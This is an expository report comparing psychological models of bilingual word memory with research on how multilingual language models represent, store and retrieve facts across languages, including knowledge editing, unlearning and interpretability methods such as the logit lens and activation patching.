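# What bilingual memory research suggests about where language models keep knowledge

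## Storage, representation and access in people and in language models

A multilingual language model learns from text in many languages and can answer questions in any of them. Suppose that one such model learns that Elena Marsh, a novelist invented for this example, was born in Vienna, and that every sentence it ever processes about her is in Turkish. If a user asks in Turkish where she was born, the model answers "Viyana", which is Turkish for Vienna. If the user asks in English, the model may well name some other city. A fluent Turkish–English bilingual who had read the same sentences would probably answer "Vienna" without difficulty.

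Psychologists have asked since the 1950s whether people who speak two languages keep one store of knowledge or two, and language model researchers now borrow their findings. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) begin with the observation that the bilingual brain largely shares meanings across languages but processes word forms (the spelling or sound of a word) separately, then ask how a model arranges its facts. Whether this comparison is useful depends on which aspects of human memory are compared with which aspects of a model.

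The Marsh example is close to an experiment that researchers have run. For a test called TOFU, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, had OpenAI's model GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictitious authors, starting from attributes such as birthplace, birth year and the parents' professions. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, translated this material into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They then gave the open model Qwen2.5-7B extra training on the authors in one language at a time and asked about them in all five. A second program judged whether each answer meant the same as the correct one. The scores are out of 100:

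| Taught in | Asked in English | Asked in Chinese | Asked in German | Asked in Russian | Asked in Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93 | 14 | 11 | 15 | 10 |
| Chinese | 8 | 82 | 9 | 14 | 4 |
| German | 16 | 12 | 90 | 16 | 7 |
| Russian | 12 | 13 | 5 | 95 | 7 |
| Turkish | 11 | 10 | 5 | 11 | 99 |

Facts taught in Turkish score 99 when the question is in Turkish and 11 when it is in English. Facts taught in English do just as badly when the question is in Turkish. The scores come from small samples of authors, two of the 200 at a time, so differences of a few points between cells mean little. Some of the low scores may be too high, because Maini and colleagues told GPT-4 to invent each name to suit the author's place of birth, and a model could guess a few birthplaces from the names alone. (This is why Elena Marsh's name gives no hint of Vienna.) The model also learned these facts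 in a short period of extra training, which is not how models learn most facts. Still, *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026), which kept Persian text about certain subjects out of a model's continued training, found that some facts learned in English could be retrieved in Persian, but most could not.

### Words, facts and occasions

Knowing a word is different from knowing a fact. Knowing that *Viyana* and *Vienna* name the same city is word knowledge, a link between two word forms and one meaning. The fact that Marsh was born there links a person to a place, and someone who knows it could express it in any language that has names for both. A language model can translate *Viyana* into *Vienna* and still get Marsh's birthplace wrong in English. Much of the psychology of bilingual memory, including its best-known models, deals with words, so a finding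 about how people translate *Viyana* into *Vienna* does not by itself predict anything about knowledge of Marsh's birthplace.

In 1972 the psychologist Endel Tulving distinguished semantic memory, which is general knowledge of the world, from episodic memory, which is memory of events a person lived through. A reader who knows that Marsh came from Vienna is using semantic memory. If the same reader remembers the Turkish magazine, the waiting room and the rain outside, that is episodic memory. It can also help the reader recall the fact, since a question in Turkish may bring back the waiting room, which may bring back Vienna.

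Training changes a language model but ordinarily leaves no separate record of when or where a sentence appeared. Models do sometimes reproduce passages from their training text word for word, but that is memory for wording rather than for an event. What a model holds about Marsh is therefore closer to semantic memory, so comparing models with people requires more care when the human results concern life events than when they concern facts.

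### From a question to an answer

A model handles text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. "Elena Marsh was born in" is perhaps half a dozen tokens. For each token, the model computes a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state, which a stack of layers revises one after another. XGLM, a multilingual model discussed below, has 32 layers. After the last layer, the model uses the last token's hidden state to score every token it could produce next. If it completes the sentence correctly, "Vienna" scores highest.

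The rules for revising the lists are the weights, billions of numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model answers questions. Hidden states last only while the model processes a particular text. So if Marsh's birthplace is anywhere in the model between conversations, it is in the weights.

Each layer makes its revision in two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the state at "in" can take up something from the state at "Marsh". The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron, also called the feed-forward layer) then works on one token's state at a time. Each part adds its result to what was there before:

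new state = old state + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

Researchers often describe the MLP as a lookup from keys to values. The description goes back to Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. An MLP has two large tables of weights. Each row of the first table is a key, and the model measures how strongly the incoming state matches it. Each key has a partner in the second table, its value, which is another list of numbers. The MLP multiplies every value by the strength of its key's match and adds up the results:

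output = (match with key 1 × value 1) + (match with key 2 × value 2) + …

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 of the keys in a 16-layer English model and collected the training passages that best matched each one. Human annotators found at least one recognisable pattern for every sampled key. One key in the top layer matched passages about television shows, and one in a lower layer matched phrases in which someone or something is part of a group.

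A fact such as the link between Marsh and Vienna is more likely to be spread across many key–value pairs, each of which also contributes to other facts, than stored in a single pair with Marsh as the key and Vienna as the value. In the same study, a typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 pairs in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the word that the layer as a whole ranked highest was not the top-ranked word of any single pair.

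The simple picture still shows how language could get in the way. In a made-up example, a single pair holds the birthplace. The Turkish question produces a state that matches the pair's key with a strength of 0.9, but the English question's words lead to a somewhat different state, which matches with a strength of 0.1. The same value therefore enters the sum at a ninth of the strength in English, and a more common birthplace, such as London, gets the higher score. In this example, the model gets the English answer wrong even though the fact is stored.

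### Where the three come apart

This report distinguishes between representation, storage and access. A *representation* is the pattern of activity that an input produces in a person's neurons or a model's hidden states. *Storage* is whatever lasts and makes a fact recoverable, namely the connections between neurons in a person or the weights in a model. *Access* is whether the person or model retrieves a stored fact when asked a given question in a given language.

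A language model may represent Marsh in much the same way when asked about her in Turkish and in English, yet fail to extract her birthplace in English. This is an inference from work by Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), who examined only facts that the models already got right. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* traces how multilingual models complete sentences such as "The capital of France is" in several languages, including Turkish. Fierro and colleagues took the hidden state at the last token of an English sentence and inserted it while the model processed a second sentence, in another language and about a different country or person. The model then often gave the right answer for the second sentence's subject, but in English. They conclude that the representations of the subject and the relation (capital of, born in) are largely independent of language, while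 the step that extracts the answer is language-specific.

Xiang and colleagues tested unreachable facts more directly by asking in English about authors the model had been taught about in Turkish, and telling it to answer in Turkish. The score rose by 33 points. This suggests that, for many of the authors' details, the model could reach the fact from an English question but failed to produce the answer in English. However, answering in Turkish may also help the model reach the fact. Once it has begun a Turkish sentence about Marsh, the preceding words resemble those it learned from, and they may supply the missing cue. Under either explanation, well over half of the gap between 11 and 99 remains, so some failures may occur earlier, as in the key-matching example.

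*Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) provides further evidence that models can store facts they fail to recall. It improved models' recall by routing questions through other languages, without changing the weights or adding outside information, so the recovered facts must already have been in the weights. People experience the same thing when a name is on the tip of their tongue.

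A model can also have access to a fact in two languages without shared storage. Suppose the model had read about Marsh in English as well. It would answer correctly in both languages, and it might be using one stored fact or two separate copies. Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency* that we cannot tell which from the answers alone. They changed a model's answer in one language to a wrong one, then asked the same question in another. If the wrong answer appeared there too, the model was using something shared by both languages. They found many pairs of languages in which a model gave the same factual answers, yet a change made in one language did not carry over to the other.

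Separate copies are the obvious explanation, and *Skill Issue* (2026) summarizes this line of work as showing that knowledge that looks consistent is often stored twice. That conclusion is a little hasty because it assumes that the change altered the place where the model stores the fact. Verma and colleagues warn that the layer such methods write to is not necessarily where a fact is stored. A method could leave a shared fact intact and only redirect questions asked in one language, which would produce the same outward behavior as two copies.

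This problem is harder for researchers who study bilingual people. They have to infer how knowledge is stored from what people recall, how quickly, and with what hints, and each test may itself leave a trace in memory. Researchers who study a language model can change specific weights, test the changed model, and start again from an untouched copy.

### Changing a fact and removing one

*Knowledge editing* means changing a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, for example that Marsh was born in Graz. People usually do this because the old answer was wrong or is out of date, and retraining a large model would cost far too much.

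*Unlearning* is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge (the *forget set*) and keep the rest, including facts it must not lose (the *retain set*). Maini and colleagues consider a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article and wants a model to stop answering questions about them. Laws on the "right to be forgotten" increasingly support this wish.

Editing and unlearning both usually start from examples in one language, the *source language*, while users may ask in any other, the *query language*. Verma and colleagues edited facts in English in the model Llama-3.1-8B. With one method, AlphaEdit, the new answer became more likely than the old one for 97 per cent of facts in English on one set of questions, 90 per cent in German and 58 per cent in Chinese. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, report that a Llama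 3 model trained in English to forget a set of TOFU authors passed the benchmark's test of forgetting in English, Spanish and Italian, but failed it for the same authors when the questions were in Hindi in its own script. They call each way of getting at the same information an *access path*. Translation is about the simplest, since anyone who can use a translation program can try it.

Failures like these raise the possibility of *suppression*, in which a model stops expressing a fact but still contains the information. Suppressing the old answer may be enough to correct a wrong birthplace, but it may not be enough to remove private details, since a question in another language, or a cleverer one, could still retrieve them.

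When someone changes or removes a fact in one language, the desired result in the others is mostly clear. Correcting or removing Marsh's birthplace ought to take effect in every language. A correction to the Turkish spelling of *Viyana* ought to stay in Turkish, which is one more reason to distinguish words from facts. The expected result of editing a fact in Turkish depends on how the model stores it. If both languages use the same weights and the method alters them, the English answer should change too. If each language has its own copy, or if both reach one stored fact by separate routes and the method changes only the Turkish route, the English answer should stay the same. These last two cases give the same answers to any question a user could ask, but they need different repairs. Someone has to find and change each separate copy, whereas one change is enough for separate routes if it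 reaches the stored fact.

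## One store or two: models of bilingual word memory

In 1953 the linguist Uriel Weinreich described three ways a person might hold a word and its translation in memory. For example, someone who speaks Turkish and English knows the words *kitap* and *book*. In a *coordinate* arrangement each word has its own meaning. In a *compound* arrangement both words lead to the same meaning. In a *subordinate* arrangement only *kitap* leads directly to a meaning, and the person understands *book* by first thinking of *kitap*.

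Psychologists soon applied these terms to people as well as to pairs of words. They expected someone who had learned both languages in one setting to have compound memories, and someone who spoke one language at home and the other at work to have coordinate memories. In 1963 Paul Kolers asked more broadly whether bilinguals keep what they know in one shared memory or in a separate memory for each language. French and Jacquet (2004) recount in *Understanding bilingual memory* that the early experiments produced highly contradictory results.

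Kroll and Tokowicz, in *Models of Bilingual Representation and Processing*, argue that the question was badly formed. Spelling, sound, grammar and meaning need not all be stored the same way, and early researchers rarely distinguished between them. Early researchers also confused storage with access, tending to assume that a person with two stores had a mental switch that opened one and closed the other. But a person could have a single store and search only the Turkish part of it, or have two stores and search both at once.

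By the 1980s most researchers had separated word forms from meanings. In this literature, a *lexicon* is a store of word forms, and the *conceptual store* holds the meanings that words of any language are thought to connect to. Models with these two levels are called hierarchical. De Groot and Barry (1992) suggest in *The multilingual community* that Weinreich may already have had the two levels in mind, since it is hard to see how a reader could get to a word's meaning without first processing its spelling or sound.

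The main evidence for a shared conceptual store is semantic priming, in which people recognize a word faster just after seeing one with a related meaning. This also happens across languages, so a Turkish–English bilingual who has just read *köpek* ("dog") should recognize *cat* faster. The case for separate lexicons rested largely on the failure to find long-lasting repetition priming between translations. People recognize a word faster if they have seen it earlier in the experiment, but seeing *chien* in a list of French words does not later speed up recognition of *dog* in a list of English ones.

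### Naming pictures and translating words

If the meanings are shared and the word forms are separate, the next question is how they connect. Potter, So and Eckardt (1984), in *Lexical and conceptual representation in beginning and proficient bilinguals*, compared two possibilities. Under the *word-association model*, a word in the second language (L2) connects only to its translation in the first language (L1), as in Weinreich's subordinate arrangement. Under the *concept-mediation model*, words in both languages connect to the conceptual store but not directly to each other, as in his compound arrangement.

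The two models differ in how many steps it takes to produce an L2 word. Suppose that a native speaker of Turkish has to say "book", either on seeing the word *kitap* or on seeing a drawing of a book:

- Word association, translating: *kitap* → *book*
- Word association, naming the picture: picture → meaning → *kitap* → *book*
- Concept mediation, translating: *kitap* → meaning → *book*
- Concept mediation, naming the picture: picture → meaning → *book*

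Translating should be clearly faster than naming a picture in the L2 under word association, but the two tasks should take about the same time under concept mediation. Potter and colleagues timed proficient Chinese–English bilinguals and American students who knew only a little French. Both groups took about as long to translate as to name pictures, which favored concept mediation even for the beginners.

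That was surprising, because many people who learn a language from a textbook feel that they understand it by going through their own language. Later experiments partly supported this impression. French and Jacquet summarize the experiments as showing a shift from word association, which describes people with low L2 proficiency well, to concept mediation, which is a good description of highly proficient people.

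### The Revised Hierarchical Model

Judith Kroll and Erika Stewart proposed in 1994 that people have both kinds of connection, but that the connections differ in strength. Their Revised Hierarchical Model has an L1 lexicon, an L2 lexicon and one conceptual store. Heredia (1996), in *Bilingual Memory*, gives a plain account of the connections and how learning might produce them:

| Connection | Strength | How it comes about |
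|---|---|---|
| L2 word → L1 word | Strong | Learners attach each new word to one they already know |
| L1 word → L2 word | Weak | Learners seldom translate in this direction |
| L1 word ↔ meaning | Strong | People use L1 words for their meanings from early childhood |
| L2 word ↔ meaning | Weak, but stronger with practice | Learners usually get to the meaning through the L1 word |

The model therefore implies that people translate by different routes in the two directions. Our Turkish speaker gets from *book* to *kitap* along a strong connection between the word forms. The connection from *kitap* back to *book* is weak, so in that direction the speaker goes through the meaning. This takes longer and should also make the speaker sensitive to anything that disturbs the choice among related meanings.

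Kroll and Stewart tested whether people translate through meaning by changing the order of the words they were given to translate. People name pictures more slowly when the pictures are grouped by category, with all the fruit together and then all the furniture, than when the categories are mixed. The usual explanation is that seeing a pear after an apple and a plum brings several related meanings to mind at once, and their names compete. Grouping doesn't slow reading aloud, because a reader can go straight from spelling to sound. So if grouping slows translation, the translator is probably going through meaning.

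They gave grouped and mixed lists to fluent Dutch–English bilinguals. Grouping slowed translation from Dutch, their first language, into English, but not translation from English into Dutch. Translation into Dutch was also faster overall. The model's unequal connections would produce both results.

A different method led to the same conclusion. In *Transfer Between Picture Naming and Translation*, Sholl, Sankaranarayanan and Kroll had English–Spanish bilinguals name pictures and then translate words, some of which stood for things they had just named. Naming the picture first helped them translate the word from L1 into L2, but not from L2 into L1. Since people must retrieve a picture's meaning to name it, Sholl and colleagues concluded that only translation from L1 into L2 goes through meaning.

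### Meanings that overlap in part

The Revised Hierarchical Model has one conceptual store but includes little detail about its contents. This may not matter much for *kitap* and *book*. Heredia gives *love* and *amor* as a harder case. He writes that English speakers can love a computer, whereas Spanish speakers reserve *amor* for fewer things.

Annette de Groot's Distributed Feature Model, developed in the 1990s, allows for such cases. In this model, a word's meaning is a set of features drawn from a pool that both languages share, so two translations can have all, some or none of their features in common. In a made-up example, *kitap* and *book* might share nine of ten features, and *love* and *amor* five of ten. De Groot expected the overlap to be large for concrete nouns and for cognates (translations that resemble each other in form, such as *Viyana* and *Vienna*), and smaller for abstract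 words. Translation should be faster when the overlap is larger.

Kroll and Tokowicz report that De Groot and colleagues confirmed the prediction about speed in several kinds of task. But speed is only indirect evidence about meaning, since people might translate cognates quickly because the words look alike. Tokowicz and three colleagues asked Dutch–English bilinguals directly how similar pairs of translations were in meaning. The bilinguals rated concrete pairs as more similar than abstract ones, but they rated cognates as no more similar than other pairs. They also gave lower ratings to words with more than one possible translation. So a person can have nearly the same meaning for one pair of words and rather different meanings for another, and Kolers's question has no single answer even for one bilingual's vocabulary.

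### Both languages at once

De Groot's model is about meaning. The Bilingual Interactive Activation model (BIA), by Ton Dijkstra, Walter van Heuven and colleagues, is a computer simulation of how bilinguals recognize written words. It has a single lexicon for both languages. Letters on the page activate every word form that resembles them, in either language, and the active words then compete.

In Dutch, *room* means "cream". If both of a Dutch–English bilingual's languages are active while they read English, the two meanings of *room* should compete. If bilinguals could search one language at a time, they would read *room* like any other English word. Many experiments support the view that both languages are active, and Kroll and Tokowicz find the evidence convincing. A person's second language can influence their reading even when the whole task is in their native language. A sentence that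 makes the next word easy to guess can reduce the other language's influence, but the language of the sentence does not seem to be enough to do so on its own.

A reader still has to settle on one language. The original BIA had "language nodes", one for each language, which suppressed words of the other language. In the 2002 revision, BIA+, these nodes only register which language a word belongs to. A separate decision stage uses the results of word recognition to carry out a task, such as translating the word or judging whether it is English, but it cannot change which words are active. BIA+ also includes the sounds and meanings of words. In this model, L2 words become active a little later than L1 words because people use them less often.

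The separate decision stage matters for the previous section's distinction between storage and access. When a bilingual speaks only Turkish all afternoon, their English words may stay active the whole time but not be selected at the decision stage.

### The dispute of 2010

By 2010 the Revised Hierarchical Model was the most widely used model in the field, but it did not easily explain many of the findings above. Brysbaert and Duyck (2010), in *Is it time to leave behind the Revised Hierarchical Model*, raised five objections and suggested that researchers start from computational models such as BIA instead. Kroll, Janet van Hell, Natasha Tokowicz and David Green defended the model in the same journal issue.

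Brysbaert and Duyck saw little evidence for separate lexicons. French and Jacquet had already pointed out that the original argument for them was weak. Seeing *chien* does not speed up later responses to *dog*, but a word does not speed up responses to a different-looking synonym in the same language either, and nobody concludes that the synonyms belong to different lexicons. A small neural network built by French shows how two languages can separate inside one store. He trained it to predict the next word in three-word sentences from two 12-word languages, with no markers separating them. After 20,000 sentences, the network's internal representations had formed a cluster for each language, although the patterns of activity still overlapped heavily. Kroll and her co-authors replied that experiments showing both languages active at once do not prove that there is one lexicon, since a person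 could search two in parallel. They are right, but their reply shows only that separate lexicons are possible.

The objection that people do not search one language at a time was easier to answer. Kroll and her co-authors said their model had never required people to do so. The drawing of two boxes may suggest that it does, but a strong connection from *book* to *kitap* would make *kitap* active whenever the person read *book*.

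Critics raised a more technical objection to that connection. In models like BIA, a reader recognizes a word when it becomes more active than its competitors. If *book* passed activation directly to *kitap*, that would strengthen a competitor and make *book* harder to recognize. Defenders answered that their model was about how people learn, translate and produce words, and that a theory of reading could not replace it. Brain recordings suggest that people reading in their L2 activate the L1 translation, though they might do so through the word's meaning rather than the direct connection.

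The fourth objection is the most damaging because it concerns the difference between the two directions of translation. Brysbaert and Duyck argued that L2 words have stronger connections to their meanings than the model allows. *Forward and Backward Word Translation by Bilinguals* (De Groot, Dannenburg and van Hell, 1994) had found that meaning affected translation in both directions. It mattered somewhat more from L1 to L2, but across all the words tested the differences between the directions were generally small. In the four experiments of *Nonverbal Context Effects in Forward and Backward Word Translation* (La Heij, Kerling and van der Velden, 1996), people translated words shown next to a color or a picture. If translation into L1 bypasses meaning, a picture with a related meaning should matter less in that direction, but if anything it mattered more. *What Number Translation Studies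 Can teach Us about the Lexico-semantic Organisation* (Duyck and Brysbaert, 2002) offered similar evidence from number words. People take longer to translate the words for larger numbers in both directions, and a number's size is part of its meaning.

Kroll and her co-authors conceded that learners can get from an L2 word to its meaning earlier than the model had assumed. They placed the remaining difference mainly in speaking, which requires going from a meaning to an L2 word. This is plausible, since most learners understand more words than they can produce. But it also gives up much of the original model, which explained fast translation into L1 by proposing that people skip the meaning.

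Lastly, Brysbaert and Duyck wanted a model to distinguish features of meaning specific to one language from those shared by both. The defenders largely agreed. They had never offered the single conceptual store as a full theory of meaning, and Kroll and Tokowicz had reviewed de Groot's model favorably.

The defense depends largely on the claim that the critics had judged a model of speaking and translating by evidence about reading. In response, Brysbaert, Verreyt and Duyck (2010), in *Models as hypothesis generators and models as roadmaps*, analyzed how other researchers cited the model. They found that researchers had used it to guide work on word recognition as often as work on word production, so the field had evidently used it for more than its inventors intended.

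### First language or dominant language

The model remains in use, and a recent German–English study, *Mental representation of words and concepts in late multilingualism*, largely confirmed it. The first experiment added abstract words and picture naming in the L2, and native German speakers with advanced English showed the expected differences in translation route and speed. A second experiment tested people who were native speakers of neither language. The results suggest that the model also applies between two languages learned later, though the language of the experiment and of the surroundings may have affected the results.

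At first, these results seem hard to reconcile with Heredia's. He tested highly proficient Spanish–English bilinguals on common words. The direction of translation made no difference for concrete words, but abstract words took longer to translate from L2 into L1, the reverse of what Kroll and Stewart had found. However, his participants had received most of their schooling in English, their L2, and used it more in daily life. Heredia proposed replacing L1 and L2 in the model with the more dominant and the less dominant language. English then takes the place of the L1, and translating abstract words out of the dominant language is again slower. He acknowledges that this change does not explain his result for concrete words.

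Dominance can also explain the second German experiment, because if connection strength depends on use, neither language has to be the person's first. It is also the easier idea to apply to language models, which are usually trained on many languages at once, but on far more text in some than in others.

The model also survives partly because it is convenient. *Translation direction and word familiarity in word translation*, a study of Japanese learners of English, used it despite its inconsistent record because models derived from BIA assume that both languages have the same script. This restriction applies to the simulations but apparently not to people, since researchers have found priming between Hebrew and English.

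The evidence that two languages share meanings is much stronger than the evidence that their word forms are stored separately. Verma and colleagues start from the idea that word forms are processed separately. That idea is therefore a safer guide if it means that the two languages produce different patterns of activity, rather than that they have separate stores.

### Where shared meaning might come from

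De Groot's model describes how much two meanings overlap, but not how a person acquires the features. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing a translation pair by the cross-linguistic company it keeps*, propose that the overlap comes from context. If the words that surround *book* in English correspond to the words that surround *kitap* in Turkish, a bilingual will come to treat the two as meaning nearly the same thing. The meanings of *love* and *amor* will stay further apart if the words around them correspond less closely.

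To test this, Liu and colleagues built a program that measures how consistently two words appear in corresponding contexts across two languages. The program is unsupervised, which means it learns from patterns in text without being given the right answers. It reproduced the advantage that bilinguals show for concrete words when they judge translations from L1 to L2. Bilinguals also processed pairs with more consistent contexts faster and rated them as more similar, and consistency predicted their speed better than concreteness did.

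The simulation shows that text contains enough information to reproduce the pattern, but not that context produces the shared meaning. Words may appear in similar contexts because they already mean similar things, in which case the program is measuring a result of the shared meaning. People also learn what a book is by holding one, whereas a language model trained only on text can learn only from context. Liu and colleagues' proposal therefore comes close to describing how such a model could acquire shared meanings at all. The same experiments supported three assumptions of the Revised Hierarchical Model, so Liu and colleagues mainly dispute feature-based accounts of meaning rather than the hierarchical arrangement.

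### A working version

*Modeling Bilingual Naming Performance Through Laterally-Connected SOMs* (Prabhakaran, Grasemann and colleagues, 2026) extends BiLex, an existing simulation of that arrangement, to account for response times and common naming errors. BiLex consists of three self-organizing maps, which are grids in which neighboring units learn to respond to similar inputs. One map holds meanings, one holds Spanish word forms and one holds English word forms. Each map has 90 by 90 units, and connections run between all three maps.

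The vocabulary has 792 words, of which 664 name specific things, such as a horse, and 128 name categories, such as animals. To give the specific words meanings, the researchers had OpenAI's model GPT-4o answer 682 yes-or-no questions about each one. They started training the second language's map at step 50 of 500 if the language was learned early, and at step 250 if it was learned at age 15 or later.

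To simulate picture naming with BiLex, the researchers activate the item on the map of meanings, and activity spreads to both word maps. Within each map, nearby units strengthen one another and distant units inhibit one another until one word in the required language stands out. If no word stands out in time, the simulation gives no answer. It can also settle on a wrong word, such as *cat* for a dog, so the researchers could compare its mistakes with people's.

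The researchers used the Boston Naming Test, in which people name 60 line drawings of increasing difficulty. The only group of bilinguals large enough for statistical tests was 12 people whose first language was Spanish and who had learned English early. They named 62.9 per cent of the drawings correctly in Spanish, against 68.3 per cent for BiLex, which was not a statistically significant difference. In English they scored 74.7 per cent and BiLex 55.0 per cent, a significant difference. The researchers had chosen the time limit to fit human accuracy and errors as well as possible, so even the Spanish match is modest evidence.

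BiLex failed in English. These people were better in English, their L2, than in Spanish, their L1, while BiLex was better in its L1. Heredia's distinction applies here. BiLex represents a bilingual's history by when L2 training starts, and a later start leaves the L2 weaker. It has no setting for a person who grew up with Spanish but later used English more.

BiLex shows that a model with one map of meanings and two maps of words can produce something like bilingual naming, including some of its errors. It cannot show that people share meanings across languages, because its designers built that sharing in by giving each thing a single list of features for both Spanish and English.

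Those lists do contain knowledge of a sort, such as whether a horse has a given property. But to name a drawing, the simulation only has to map the whole list to a word. It is never tested on a single property, in Spanish or in English. Nearly all the experiments in this section also leave out such a test, since they have people name things, translate words, or judge whether two words match.

The Revised Hierarchical Model and BIA+ do not represent facts such as Elena Marsh's birthplace. One could stretch de Groot's model to treat "born in Vienna" as a feature of Marsh, available to both languages. A bilingual who had read this fact in Turkish should then recall it equally well in Turkish and in English, but we cannot test this by timing how fast people translate *kitap* into *book*.

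## Shared meaning in the layers of a multilingual model

The hierarchical models of bilingual memory can be compared directly with the layers of a language model, whose hidden states researchers can record. In this comparison, the early layers correspond to the word forms a person reads, the middle layers to the conceptual store, and the last layers to the word forms a person says.

If that is right, *kitap* and *book* should produce different hidden states near the input, similar ones in the middle, and different ones again near the output, where the model predicts the next word in Turkish or English.

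### English words in the middle layers

After the last layer, a model compares the hidden state with a list of numbers for every token it could produce, and converts the scores into probabilities:

probabilities = softmax(U × hidden state)

U is the table of those lists, and softmax is a function that makes the probabilities add up to one. The *logit lens*, which the blogger nostalgebraist proposed in 2020, applies this step to the hidden state from an earlier layer, as if the model ended there. This gives a provisional next word for each layer.

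*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used the logit lens on Llama-2, a family of models from Meta. English made up 89.7 per cent of its training text and Chinese 0.13 per cent. A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations and then a fifth French word, *fleur*, for the model to translate. The researchers chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English translations, so that they could compare the probabilities of 花 and "flower" at every layer.

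In the largest version, which has 80 layers, neither word had any noticeable probability in the first 40. From layer 41 to layer 70 the English word was more probable, although nothing in the prompt was in English. The Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers. The pattern was similar when the model had to fill a gap in a Chinese sentence.

Wendler and colleagues concluded that the middle layers of Llama-2 represent concepts, and that these concepts lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones. They rejected the alternative that the model translates *fleur* into "flower" and then "flower" into 花, which would resemble Weinreich's subordinate arrangement, in which a learner understands *book* by first thinking of *kitap*. They measured how much of each hidden state points in directions that affect the scores of tokens. Until layer 70, the figure was only about a fifth of what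 it is for a typical token's own list of numbers, so most of the state did not affect the next word and the logit lens could not detect it.

In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested more directly whether meanings are shared. They compared hidden states for matching and non-matching pairs drawn from 5,260 English sentences and their professional Chinese translations. The states for a sentence and its translation were more similar than those for unrelated sentences, most clearly in the middle layers. This was true of Llama-2, Llama-3, the mainly Chinese model Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, whose training text had no dominant language.

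The logit lens gave different results for these models. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text, its states were closer to English words from layer 17 to layer 31. Baichuan-2's states were closer to Chinese words even when the text was English. In BLOOM, no language stood out, and the nearest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. BLOOM represents translations similarly without any sign of a pivot language, so shared meaning and a lean towards English are separate findings.

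Wu and colleagues also tested whether the model uses these shared representations. They subtracted the hidden state for "Bad" from the one for "Good" and added the difference to Llama-3's hidden states while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. This shifted the text's sentiment about as well as using Spanish or Chinese words did.

### Shared features

A hidden state is a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number in it rarely has one clear meaning. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that learns to rewrite hidden states as combinations of *features*, which are directions that are often easier to interpret:

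hidden state ≈ constant + (strength 1 × feature 1) + (strength 2 × feature 2) + …

A sparse autoencoder represents each of a model's internal states with a few features from a large set. If the same feature is active for plural nouns in Turkish, French and Hebrew, the model probably has a representation of plurality that these languages share.

In *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*, Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025) looked for such features in Llama-3-8B and Aya-23-8B, a model designed for 23 languages. For each language and each grammatical concept, such as gender or tense, they trained a classifier to detect the concept from the states in a middle layer. They then identified the 32 features that influenced each classifier most. Up to half of these features were shared across languages, and one was among the most influential in all 15 languages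 that mark grammatical gender.

Removing every feature that mattered in at least two languages reduced the classifiers' average performance in Llama-3 to 61 per cent, which is close to guessing. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of them reduced it to 64 per cent, so a small group of features accounted for most of the drop. Brinkmann and colleagues also used the features to change the grammar of the model's translations, which suggests that the model uses them too. The classifier results alone could not show this, because a classifier may rely on information that the model does not use.

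Anthropic has found similar overlap in Claude 3.5 Haiku. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) uses attribution graphs, which diagram the intermediate steps between a prompt and its answer. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the same prompt in three languages goes through similar circuits, or sets of connected features. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and other languages, and found shared circuits even when the training text included no English or had no dominant language.

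These results support the comparison for representation, but they do not show that the middle layers are a conceptual store, because hidden states last only while the model processes a text. If Turkish and English sentences about Marsh produce similar states in those layers, later layers receive similar input in both languages, but the weights that supply her birthplace could still respond to only one language.

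### How a model recalls a birthplace

Recalling a fact takes more steps than translating *fleur*. Suppose that a model has to complete *Elena Marsh'ın doğum yeri*, which is Turkish for "Elena Marsh's place of birth is", and succeeds. According to Fierro and colleagues, the process in models such as XGLM and EuroLLM goes roughly like this:

1. **Subject.** As the model processes the name, its layers add information about Marsh to the hidden state at the name's last token.
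2. **Relation.** The hidden state at the last token of the whole prompt comes to represent what the sentence asks for, namely a place of birth.
3. **Language.** The same state then comes to represent the language of the answer, Turkish.
4. **Extraction.** In the later layers, attention and MLPs use this state to get the answer from the information about Marsh, and *Viyana* receives the highest score.

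The evidence for this order comes from the experiments in which Fierro and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state from one run of the model into the same layer of another, a method called *activation patching*. The answer depends on the layer at which they make the swap. These examples show typical outcomes:

| State copied from | Inserted into | Answer | What the state represents by then |
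|---|---|---|---|
| "France's capital is" (middle layer) | The Spanish for "The official language of France is" | *París*, in Spanish | The relation, but not yet the language |
| "France's capital is" (later layer) | The Spanish for "The capital of Germany is" | *Berlin*, in English | The relation and the language, but not yet the answer |
| "The capital of France is" (later still) | "The language spoken in Germany is" | *Paris* | The answer |

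Fierro and colleagues' results suggest that the state a model uses to extract an answer already includes the choice of language, such as Turkish. In the simple three-stage picture, the model would first find a language-neutral meaning, the city of Vienna, and then put it into Turkish. If the language is already part of that state, a model might retrieve a fact for "place of birth, in Turkish" but not for "place of birth, in English". Fierro and colleagues studied only facts that the models already knew in the language of the question, so this is a possible explanation for failures rather than an observed one.

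The results also show that "the middle layers" is too coarse a description, because in the same layer, the state at Marsh's name may represent facts about her while the state at the end of the prompt represents only what is being asked. The last step also differs between languages. Attention does most of the extraction in English, as in English-only models, but MLPs play a prominent role in most other languages.

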